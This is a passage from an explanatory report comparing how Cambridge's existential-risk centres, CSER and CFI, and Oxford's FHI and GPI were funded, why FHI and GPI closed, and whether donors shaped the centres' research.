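Trinity College, one of Cambridge's wealthiest colleges, set up the Isaac Newton Trust in 1988 and has funded it every year since. The trustees are all senior academics at the university, according to the Trust's *Our Charitable Status*. In the year to June 2019, Trinity gave £1.5 million of the Trust's £2.0 million income, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements*. CSER's grant was therefore worth about a third of one year's income for the Trust. The grant did not come from the Chest, the university's general budget.

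The Trust could afford such a large grant because in 2015 its trustees decided that they held more unspent income than the charity's purpose could justify, and began to offer "strategic grants" of up to £1 million over five years. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19 explains that these were for large projects that mattered to the university as a whole, and that they sometimes helped to secure outside donations. But the Trust's investments fell from £13.6 million to £9.6 million in the year to June 2019, by which time they only just covered the grants it had already promised. If CSER had applied two years later, much less money would probably have been available.

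Cambridge groups its faculties into six Schools, and applicants for a strategic grant had to go through the head of a School or a pro-vice-chancellor. The Isaac Newton Trust listed CSER's grant under the School of Arts and Humanities, with Huw Price as the applicant, so someone senior in the university had presumably agreed to put the centre forward. The competition was much less selective than the European one that CSER had lost in 2013. Nine projects applied, seven reached the second round, and all seven received at least part of what they wanted, according to the Trust's *Annual Report* for 2017–18.

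The strategic grants that year ranged from £20,000 to £750,000 and totalled £1.9 million, of which CSER received more than a third. The Trust's director, Laurie Friday, wrote that one application was for "funding to secure the future of a major research Centre". The centre was almost certainly CSER, since the only other research centre on the list of awards was new.

The Isaac Newton Trust prefers to help projects start and commits itself for no more than five years at a time, but it can support a centre for longer. CRASSH, the humanities centre that hosted CSER, received three grants from the Trust between 2000 and 2010, worth £2.5 million in total. The Trust lists CSER only among its strategic grants for 2016 to 2019, not among those for the next three years.

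### How the matching worked

The Trust described its grant as "partial support" for the three researchers. Divided equally, it came to about £44,500 a year each, or roughly four-fifths of the £56,000 direct cost in the earlier example. The share was probably higher at 2018 salaries. CSER had to find the rest, along with the cost of any workshops and administrators. The Trust would not cover the apprenticeship levy, a tax of 0.5 per cent on salaries, because it thought the university should pay it as the employer.

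CSER later announced that philanthropists and foundations had provided "matching funds" for the grant. Some funders pay only once the matching money arrives, while others use their grant to encourage further gifts. The Trust's policy was to help the university attract matching money wherever possible, and it reported that applicants sometimes could not take up an award because the other funding had not arrived. The Trust does not seem to have published the conditions of CSER's grant. If donors had to match it pound for pound, the grant and matching funds would have totalled £1.34 million, or about £267,000 a year, enough to cover the direct costs of nearly five postdoctoral researchers.

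A matched grant gives a fundraiser a good argument because each donor can believe that their pound brings in another, though this is often only partly true. The gift brought in no extra money if the Trust would have paid anyway, or if CSER could have found a different donor. The Trust's support may have helped more as a recommendation. A private donor in 2018 could not easily judge research on human extinction, but could see that a group of senior Cambridge scientists and scholars had agreed to fund it.

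By September 2019 CSER had used some of the Trust's money to hire a researcher on global justice and the governance of global risks, funded until 2023, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. CSER did not name the funder of the grant for up to four more researchers, but that grant may also have been part of the matched package. Its terms were unusually open, since candidates could come from any relevant field and propose new areas of work.

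### The donors for 2019 to 2024

CSER announced its funding for 2019 to 2024 in the winter of 2019–20. It wrote that the money marked its change from a "start-up" research group to "an established part of the landscape", both in Cambridge and in global debates. Catherine Rhodes had already become executive director, in April 2019, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had become co-director and taken over the AI programme that CSER shared with CFI. CSER had a much firmer reputation than in 2012, but most of the researchers still had temporary contracts, and much of the new money would run out in 2024.

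The ten donors it thanked included the Isaac Newton Trust, TWCF, FLI, SFF and BERI. Only some of the other five had an obvious interest in existential risk.

The Hauser-Raspe Foundation belongs to the technology entrepreneur Hermann Hauser and his wife, Pamela Raspe. It gives mainly to education and health, according to the Charity Commission's *Hauser-Raspe Foundation*. The couple had long supported Cambridge, and their foundation gave £8 million towards building the Hauser Forum, a centre for entrepreneurs that the University of Cambridge opened in 2010. The foundation had also paid for some of the CSER workshops at the time of the 2018 conference.

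It is unclear what the foundation paid for after 2019, but its later gifts to CSER must have been fairly small. Open Charities' *Hauser-Raspe Foundation* lists the foundation's total spending as £167,595 in the year to May 2021 and about £179,000 over the next four years combined. Even if all of that £179,000 had gone to CSER, it would have paid for less than one postdoctoral researcher a year. The foundation may have given more before June 2020.

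The Blavatnik Family Foundation, the charity of the billionaire investor Len Blavatnik, presumably paid for CSER's Blavatnik Public Lectures. Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the American intelligence services, gave one in October 2019. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist who campaigns for nuclear disarmament, spoke later that month. In November, Grethe Helene Evjen spoke about the Svalbard seed vault, which stores seeds in the Arctic in case crops are lost elsewhere. Rachel Bronson, whose organisation sets the Doomsday Clock, spoke in March 2020. CSER then had to postpone two more lectures, one on sustainable finance and one on how to measure social welfare, because of Covid-19, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*.

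The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which paid for the three-year post on population and the environment, has supported CSER for an unusually long time and was funding a new post there in 2026. An environmental foundation can find this work worth funding without having a view about superintelligent machines.

Ahren Innovation Capital is an investment firm that backs young science and technology companies. Luke Ding was the only individual CSER named, though it also thanked "other generous benefactors". CSER did not link Ahren or Ding to a particular project. They may have supplied some of the matching money, which CSER could have used for the parts of the three salaries the Trust did not pay.

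CSER also planned biosecurity work for these years but did not name a donor for it. Rhodes was to lead a collaboration with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, which launched at the House of Lords in July 2019. The initiative then brought specialists to Cambridge to draw up 100 questions about British biosecurity that researchers should answer. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was involved in the work and planned to spend about a day a week at CSER.

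By this time the university had also appointed Ellen Quigley, CSER's researcher on investment and climate, to work with its chief financial officer on responsible investment. Two part-time research assistants joined her, with funding until June 2020. The project was small, but it gave the university's central administration a practical reason to want CSER's help, beyond the prestige of its research on existential risk.

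### A new institute and a master's course

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which CSER and CFI joined at its launch in November 2023, teaches as well as doing research. *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' national directory, lists master's courses in AI ethics and in human-inspired AI, a doctoral programme, and an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The MPhil, a one-year master's degree, is CSER's own course.

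A shared institute can also employ staff whom a small centre would struggle to pay. By May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity had a manager, and CFI had a coordinator for its postgraduates. The staff page does not show who pays them, but a research funder is unlikely to pay for someone to manage three centres.

ITH still depends partly on donations. *The Institute for Technology and Humanity*, from the University of Cambridge, asks for gifts by card or direct debit and invites larger donors to discuss their "philanthropic goals".

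The university sought to hire two assistant professors to set up and lead the MPhil. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* describes the degree as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, with the first students due in October 2025. The university wanted the two to have different backgrounds and to be able to teach subjects such as risk assessment, the modelling of complex systems, and policy. They could specialise in areas such as future technologies, the breakdown of global systems or international security.

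Both posts were fixed-term, and a permanent post for CSER's director also depended on the success of the course. The university's caution was reasonable, since nobody knew how many people would pay to study global risk for a year, but it made it harder for CSER to attract good teachers, because it couldn't promise them a job once the new course was running well.

At least one researcher moved into a teaching post. The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) listed Charlotte Hammer as a research affiliate in July 2024 and, by August 2026, as Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience, specialising in health security. Her title matches the name of the master's course, so she may hold one of the two posts.

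### What fees and permanent posts change

A grant pays the full agreed amount until its end date. Fees have no end date, but they rise and fall with the number of students who enrol each year. Neither the course's budget nor its student numbers seem to be public, so the figures in this example are invented. If two assistant professors cost £75,000 each a year, and CSER kept £10,000 of each student's fee after the university took its share, fifteen students would pay for both teachers. With only twelve students, CSER would be £30,000 short, which it might cover from a gift or by cutting other costs. A three-year grant of £150,000 a year would be safer while it lasted, but CSER would lose all of it in the fourth year unless the funder renewed it.

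Fee income also gives a centre more freedom. A foundation grant pays for a particular project, such as one on volcanoes or food, but a centre can spend the fees left over after teaching on an administrator or a workshop. However, much of the staff time that fees pay for goes to teaching, so a researcher who used to spend the autumn writing a paper may have to spend it preparing lectures and marking essays. If most of the students come from abroad, a change in visa rules could also do as much damage as losing a grant.

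The course also gives CSER some protection against closure, because the university needs people to teach the students it has admitted until they finish. With a one-year degree this protection is brief, but the university decides each year whether to admit another group, and administrators may find it easier to let a course continue than to end it. A research project, by contrast, closes without anyone having to decide to end it.

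Established posts matter most between grants. If a centre has six researchers whose contracts all end in the same summer, and each application for new money has an even chance of success, the centre will keep three of them on average but may keep none. If two of the six have established posts, it will keep at least those two, who can write the next applications on a university salary. CSER had used Jaan Tallinn's seed money and its other early gifts to pay for time for writing applications in the same way.

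There is no sign yet that the university has created an established post for CSER. The Chest is in deficit, so the university has good reason to be careful about permanent commitments, and a new department with a few dozen students is competing for them with subjects that have had hundreds of students for generations.

CSER's one clearly permanent post is the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The donor Carl Feinberg endowed the chair, according to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, and asked for the title to include Martin Rees's name. He made the gift through Cambridge in America, the university's American fundraising body, according to that body's *Carl Feinberg*.

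The university has not published the exact sum. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, it would need an endowment of about £4 million to fund a professor who cost £160,000 a year, roughly what FLI's grant provided for the director. The professor could teach on the MPhil, supervise doctoral students and apply for grants without a contract about to expire, but the endowment would not pay for a research team. It is not clear whether anyone had taken up the chair by late 2026. Sonja Amadae, CSER's director, told the University of Cambridge that the gift was a "springboard" and that she hoped to raise more money at the same level.

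### CSER in 2026

CSER's exact size in 2026 is as hard to establish as CFI's, and CSaP's lists of CSER's members are not very reliable. In August 2026 they still included Sam Weiss Evans, whose year-long visit had ended in July 2019. The institute's own page lists Amadae, a political scientist, as Professor of International and Global History, a title probably left over from her predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly.

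Still, the names give some idea of who is on the team. The Institute for Technology and Humanity listed Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, as an assistant research professor in May 2026. CSaP's August list also included John Burden, who works on AI; Freya Jephcott; Luke Kemp; and Kennedy Mbeva, who was not on the July 2024 version. Several of these people have stayed on after the grants that first funded their jobs ended. Burden joined CSER in 2020 for a project on artificial general intelligence, and Kemp joined in 2018.

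Lalitha Sundaram, who studies the regulation of new biotechnologies, now works for both CSER and the Centre for Pandemic Risk Management at CRASSH, according to CSaP's *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*. If the two centres share the cost of her post, each needs to raise less to keep her. She is an assistant research professor, like Avin, but that title does not show whether either of them has a permanent job.

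Several of the centre's leaders have left or changed roles since 2022. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Connelly both gave up the directorship, and Rhodes, the executive director in 2019, was only a research affiliate by July 2024. The researcher Jochem Rietveld and the research assistant Alexandra Klein were on CSaP's list that month but not in August 2026. The lists do not show the reasons for these changes, which could be cuts or ordinary turnover at a centre where most people are on short contracts.

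The money known to support particular CSER posts also gives an incomplete picture, but it shows how different the end dates are.

| Post | Source of money | Known end date |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, advertised June 2026 | Grantham Foundation | 30 September 2028 |
| Researcher working with civil servants | Government-funded programme | 31 July 2029 |
| Two assistant professors for the MPhil | Not published | Fixed-term, date not known |
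| Director | Not published | First advertised for one year |
| Rees Feinberg Professorship | Endowment | None |

The share of permanent posts can't be calculated from this table because it omits most of the staff and includes a chair that may still be empty. The two research posts with end dates finish ten months apart, which is safer than the single deadline CSER faced in 2018. CSER faced a similar risk in 2024, when the matched package was due to end and the grant for up to four researchers ran out in August. It still had a research team after that year and was preparing a new course.

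## The funding and closure of Oxford's comparable centres

In April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose staff had helped to set up CSER. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre for research in philosophy and economics on how to do the most good, closed in July 2025. Both had come to rely on Open Philanthropy, while the two Cambridge centres relied mainly on other funders and were still open in 2026. FHI's closure is hard to blame on a shortage of money, because it had a large grant that it had not been able to spend. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for having several funders than it seems.

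### FHI's funders before Open Philanthropy

FHI began with a small part of a gift from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Nick Bostrom heard Martin was planning to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. FHI's share, which came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, was enough to pay a few people for three years.

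The amounts up to 2015 in this table come from Sandberg, and the last row is the total of the eight awards to FHI in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first funding | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
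| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | Awarded 2015 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | From 2016 | $20.4 million |

According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. These shares match the first four rows, so they evidently leave out the two large grants of 2015. They also omit an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement, FHI's first major piece of work.

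For several years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. They also sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The Amlin money paid for research on whether insurers who use the same catastrophe models might all make the same mistake. The work was useful, but Sandberg admits it was "not a natural fit" for FHI.

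### The Open Philanthropy awards

Open Philanthropy gave FHI a small biosecurity grant in 2016 and $2.0 million for general support in 2017. A much larger package followed in July 2018. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, it provided up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future. The donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged.

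FHI could now choose its own subjects. It started a two-year programme for young researchers, funded doctoral students across the university, and grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy awarded FHI about three times as much as CSER is known to have received in total.

But by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.3 million of the 2018 package, roughly 70 per cent of the maximum, and the rest was conditional on successful hiring. FHI could hire only through the university. Sandberg writes that much of the grant remained unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the appointments and then because the faculty stopped FHI from making them.

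### The freeze and the closure

The faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that the faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. All the former FHI staff he interviewed believed the measures were meant to throttle their work.

Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI despite the freeze. In 2021 it recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's early-career researchers, to be paid through the university. It also gave $400,000 for administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that ran effective altruism projects and shared a building with FHI. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates the $400,000 grant to November 2021, about a year after the freeze began. Open Philanthropy had presumably noticed a problem, since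 it paid for a university institute's administration through an outside charity.

FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. That month Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, also left. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

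FHI's senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology along with a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and quoted a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

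### The reasons each side gave

Oxford gave very little explanation. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Bostrom had also asked whether the email was a factor, and the university said it was not.

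FHI blamed its closure on what Sandberg called "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", a phrase the Oxford Times repeated. FHI's staff jokingly measured administrative effort in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

Sandberg blamed FHI as well as Oxford. He wrote that FHI had invested too little in university politics, had several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere would take its messages, and had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Other complaints in Ough's account are very minor. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None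 of this would close an institute by itself, but an administrator who has dealt with twenty such cases may be slow to help with the next one.

Nearly all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. The philosophers who ran the faculty have not published their version, and the head of the faculty declined Ough's request for an interview. The dates of the freeze and closure are reliable, but the faculty's motives are much less certain.

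Many of FHI's researchers continued their work elsewhere. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety company.

FHI's AI governance team became the Centre for the Governance of AI. It was a project of the Effective Ventures Foundation until it became independent in November 2024, according to the charity's accounts for the year to June 2024. Donors were evidently still willing to fund the kind of work FHI had done. The centre received about 300 applications for its winter fellowship in 2024 and more than 1,500 for the following winter.

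### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI started in 2018, also in the Faculty of Philosophy. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. Its researchers studied questions such as how much weight to give to future generations, and published many of their papers in ordinary philosophy and economics journals.

The disclosed funding of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) came almost entirely from Open Philanthropy. The first grant, in February 2018, was for £2,410,953 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*. Five more followed by October 2023, bringing the total to $17.6 million. Any other donations do not seem to be itemised in public. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2025) reported that it had at times given grants to both FHI and GPI, but this money may not have been independent of Open Philanthropy. The foundation received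 much of its income from Open Philanthropy, and part of GPI's October 2023 funding passed through it.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. It gave the date but no reason in the history on its website, and neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy seems to have publicly explained the closure.

The timing of GPI's closure is consistent with its money having run out. Open Philanthropy's awards from 2018 to 2022 came to $12.0 million, or about $2.4 million for each of GPI's first five years. At that rate of spending, the two awards of 2023, which totalled $5.6 million, would have lasted from February 2023 until about June 2025, a month before GPI closed. Open Philanthropy lists no award to GPI after the second of these, which it recommended for operational costs. This evidence is only circumstantial. GPI may have spent more slowly, and even if the money did run out, Open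 Philanthropy may have refused to renew it or GPI may not have asked.

GPI's leadership had also changed when Eva Vivalt, an economist, took over from Greaves. She was on leave from the University of Toronto and still had to return in the autumn to teach, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Such an arrangement can work well, but a director with a permanent job in another country has less need to keep a centre open than someone whose career depends on it.

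GPI did not publish a list of where its researchers went. Former members of its training programme for economists had moved to universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. GPI left its research agendas online for others to use and invited people to sign up for news of any successor. Greaves remained a professor at Oxford.

### The effective number of funders

Counting funders is a poor way to measure how diversified a centre is, because a donor of $7,000 counts as much as one of $4 million. Economists who study market concentration have a better measure. Take each funder's share of the total, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

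effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If two funders each pay half, the effective number of funders is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If one pays 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, it is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. The second funder hardly counts because the centre could not operate on its contribution alone.

Based only on money from TWCF, FLI, SFF and BERI, CSER's effective number of funders is 1.6. The calculation below adds the Isaac Newton Trust's grant, converted at $1.40 to the pound, and Jaan Tallinn's reported seed gift. It treats Tallinn, SFF and BERI as one funder because most of the money was originally his.

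| Funder of CSER | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWCF | $4,351,000 | 64% | 0.412 |
| FLI | $1,000,000 | 15% | 0.022 |
| Isaac Newton Trust | $935,000 | 14% | 0.019 |
| Tallinn, SFF and BERI | $492,000 | 7% | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **$6,778,000** | **100%** | **0.458** |

The result is 1 ÷ 0.458, or about 2.2. If FLI counts as part of Tallinn's circle, it falls to 2.1.

The true number is probably higher, because the table leaves out unpublished gifts. These include gifts from the Grantham, Blavatnik and Hauser-Raspe foundations and the early private donors, as well as CSER's share of the 2015 grant for AI strategy. If five such donors had given $400,000 each (an invented figure), the effective number would be 3.5. The table also omits Carl Feinberg's endowment, because CSER can spend only the returns.

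The same calculation is possible for the other centres, with rough exchange rates where the grants were in different currencies.

| Centre | Money counted | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| FHI to 2016 | Sandberg's 60, 20 and 20 per cent | 2.3 |
| FHI to 2016 | The same, plus FLI and the European Research Council | 4.1 |
| FHI, whole life | All of the above, plus Open Philanthropy | 2.2 |
| FHI, new awards from 2017 | Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn through SFF | 1.0 |
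| GPI | Open Philanthropy | 1.0 |
| CSER | The four funders above | 2.2 |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust and Stiftung Mercator | 1.3 |

Over its whole existence, FHI's funding was about as diversified as CSER's, based on the disclosed figures. Before Open Philanthropy's large grants, it was more diversified than CSER's has ever been on the public record. CFI got most of its known money from a single funder, yet it stayed open longer than GPI.

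This weakens the simplest version of the claim that diversified funding made Cambridge more durable. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that a twenty-year total is misleading, because a centre pays salaries every month and a donor that stopped giving in 2014 does not help pay them in 2020. On that view, the relevant figure for FHI is the 1.0 for new awards from 2017, when nearly all of its growth depended on one funder.

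CSER would also have looked fragile by this test in 2016, but it survived, partly because it found other funders in time. CFI is even harder to judge because its main grant was probably only just ending in 2025 or 2026, so it has not yet shown that it can last long without Leverhulme's money.

The formula also doesn't account for whether funders are likely to leave together. CSER has an advantage here because the Grantham Foundation cares about the environment and Tallinn mainly about AI, so a scandal or a change of fashion in one field need not affect the other.

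It is also too early to say that the Cambridge centres will outlast Oxford's. FHI lasted more than eighteen years, an age CSER will not reach until 2031, even counting from its announcement in 2012. There are only four centres to compare, two of which have closed, so almost any difference between the universities would seem to explain the outcome.

### Explanations that have little to do with money

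It is hard to explain FHI's closure by money alone. It had an unspent grant, and its largest donor gave it more after the freeze. Even if FHI had had five equal funders in 2020, the faculty could still have refused to let it hire anyone or accept new grants, because a university research centre depends on its university to issue contracts.

FHI's relations with its host faculty explain the sequence of events much better. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty of Philosophy and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's staff wanted ideas that might improve the world. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines. CSER started under CRASSH, a centre that existed to bring disciplines together, so it did not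 have to persuade a philosophy faculty to employ specialists in other subjects, such as volcanoes.

GPI is a useful comparison because it shared FHI's faculty, main donor and, from 2021, building. Open Philanthropy made four awards to GPI between 2021 and 2023, while FHI's fundraising was frozen, so the faculty cannot have objected to Open Philanthropy's money or to effective altruism as such. Ough called GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and noted that it had so far survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI later closed, but this weakens the comparison only if the faculty caused the closure, and there is no public evidence that it did.

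The quality of FHI's leadership is harder to separate from its relations with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed FHI. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

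Bostrom also led FHI for its whole life, whereas CSER has had several directors. His long tenure probably made FHI more original and certainly made it more dependent on him. The university suspended him in 2023, when FHI most needed someone to negotiate on its behalf, and nobody else could do it. CSER changed directors often, so it learned to manage without any particular one.

Teaching and permanent posts are less convincing explanations of what happened. FHI did not require its researchers to teach, and the doctoral students it funded were taking degrees in other subjects, so Oxford could close it without ending a course. It also deliberately gave staff contracts of two or three years, because dismissing anyone who proved unsuitable was so difficult. It offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of those it hired. As a side effect of this policy, the faculty could later empty FHI by letting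 staff contracts expire.

But most of CSER's researchers were on short contracts too. Its master's course and endowed chair are too recent to explain why CSER was still open when FHI closed. At GPI, the founding director's position at Oxford did not keep the institute open after she stepped down.

FHI's decline began before the controversies. Bostrom's email became public more than two years after the freeze began. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had planned to give large sums to work on the long-term future, collapsed in November 2022. Several people at FHI had travelled to and from the Bahamas, where he was based, that summer. Both scandals probably drove away some of the supporters FHI would have needed for a rescue, whatever reasons the university gave Bostrom for the closure. The scandals would have done much less damage if FHI had still been able to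 hire.

### How one donor can weaken a centre's ties

A centre with one generous outside donor no longer needs its university's approval to pay for its research, so it may stop trying to earn that approval. This is a better argument for blaming FHI's closure on its dependence on Open Philanthropy than the claim that FHI ran out of money. In its early years FHI had to write papers that other academics respected because it needed their grants, but after 2017 it no longer had to. Ough thinks the mismatch with the faculty grew as FHI began to attract money with fewer obligations.

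The grants also let FHI grow faster than its host could manage. Every appointment meant work for the faculty's administrators, even when a donor paid the salary. In 2020 a philanthropist offered to fund an expansion of FHI's Covid forecasting project, including hiring outside software engineers, but accepting the money through the university proved too difficult.

A centre with a single large donor can also see that donor as a useful ally in a dispute with its university. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that FHI should have more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the university reacted badly. A research council would have been unlikely to make such a request, and five small donors would have had trouble agreeing on one.

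This argument explains some of what happened after 2018, but the bad relations began earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who stopped working for FHI in 2015, has written that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". That was before Open Philanthropy's first grant, when FHI had several funders. GPI relied on Open Philanthropy at least as heavily and seems to have got on much better with the same faculty. Dependence on one donor probably made an existing problem worse by making FHI larger and less inclined to compromise.

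It may also matter whether a funder is inside or outside the university. Until 2014 more than half of FHI's money came through the Martin School, whose leaders were part of Oxford and wanted FHI to succeed. Nobody inside Oxford is known to have funded FHI on that scale afterwards. CSER, by contrast, started with outside money from Tallinn and won the Isaac Newton Trust's support in 2018, which gave a group of senior Cambridge academics some stake in its future. FHI's staff looked for another home within Oxford, but by then their faculty had stopped them from hiring.

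## Whether the funders shaped the research

Open Philanthropy's money changed how Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) dealt with its university and freed FHI's staff from having to write for other academics. The Cambridge centres took money from foundations with very different interests, so their research should show whether those interests mattered. An environmental foundation's funding of environmental work would not by itself show influence, because the researchers may have long wanted to do that work.

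### How money can change what people study

A funder can shape research without changing anyone's mind, by choosing among proposals that researchers would have written anyway. Researchers are then paid to work on some ideas and not others. Detecting this effect requires the rejected proposals as well as the successful ones, and some sign that work on the rejected subjects declined.

Researchers can also write their proposals to suit the funder. This is harder to detect because it happens before anyone outside sees a draft. The best evidence would be two versions of the same proposal, written for different foundations, or an admission from someone who left something out. The appearance of a subject soon after a funder offers money for it is weaker evidence.

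A grant's rules can exclude some work regardless of what the funder and the researchers think of it. This effect is the easiest to show because the rules are usually written down. The excluded work should be missing while a centre depends on restricted grants and appear when it gets less restricted funding.

There are traces of all these effects at Cambridge. The European Research Council's rejection of the 2013 bid delayed CSER's main programme by about eighteen months, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) then paid for much the same work by many of the same people. The 2014 application on geoengineering also failed, but the philosopher Adrian Currie later took up the subject at CSER. His 2018 paper discussed whether research on cooling the planet might weaken efforts to cut emissions, and why the necessary experiments are so hard to run. The failed application may therefore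 have deprived CSER of a project with climate scientists without ending its work on the topic.

It is hard to say how far CSER and CFI tailored their proposals to their funders, because their unsuccessful drafts are not public. The second Templeton programme emphasised technology and extinction less than the first, and practical policies more. CSER may have adjusted its language for a foundation that wanted visible results, or it may have learned from four years of research that the original subject was too narrow. CFI's proposal also suited the Leverhulme Trust's competition for original, disruptive research very well, but any successful application looks well suited in hindsight.

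Some work is done openly for funders. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted for CSER to a parliamentary committee on risk, cites a 2020 review by SJ Beard and Phil Torres of what drives global catastrophic risk. According to its subtitle, it is a "review and proposal for the Global Challenges Foundation". An organisation that asks for a report influences its subject, though not necessarily its conclusions.

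The rules limited CSER's hiring of administrators, and they may have limited the research too. The Leverhulme Trust does not fund medical research, so CFI could not easily have spent its main grant on a clinical programme. Three-year grants also make it hard to study slow changes, such as whether a government still uses a new warning system ten years after adopting it. CSER's grant for up to four researchers who could propose new areas of work was the closest thing to a test of less restricted funding, but it is not clear which later projects it paid for.

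### Where each subject came from

The table compares the earliest known sign of each subject with the first funding known to have supported it. It lists CSER's subjects first, then CFI's.

| Subject | Earliest known sign | First known money |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Part of CSER's early plans; failed geoengineering application in 2014 | Grantham Foundation, by 2019 |
| Biosecurity | Flu workshop and bird flu debate, by early 2015 | Early gifts, then TWCF from October 2015 |
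| Population ethics | Partha Dasgupta's part in the January 2013 bid | TWCF, October 2015 |
| Systemic risk | Classification of catastrophes, 2018 | TWCF's first grant, then its second |
| Volcanoes | Lara Mani's doctorate, before she joined CSER | TWCF, 2020 |
| Nuclear weapons | Chapter on AI and nuclear weapons, 2019 | No dedicated grant known |
| Global justice | Parliamentary group for future generations, January 2018 | Isaac Newton Trust, by September 2019 |
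| Stories about AI | Huw Price's ten original projects | Leverhulme Trust |
| Gender and justice | Fairness of machine learning, also among the ten | Christina Gaw for gender, September 2020 |
| Animal minds | "Different kinds of intelligence", a theme in December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust |

Most of CSER's research subjects predated the grants that paid for them. The simplest explanation is the founders' existing interests. Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century*, about threats humanity might not survive, by 2004, eight years before CSER existed. Dasgupta had long worked on what people owe to later generations. He and William Sutherland, the conservation scientist who led the horizon-scanning, already worked at Cambridge, as did many of the other people CSER could most easily ask for help. If the same three people had founded the centre at a university without conservation scientists,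 it might have had the same funders but quite different research.

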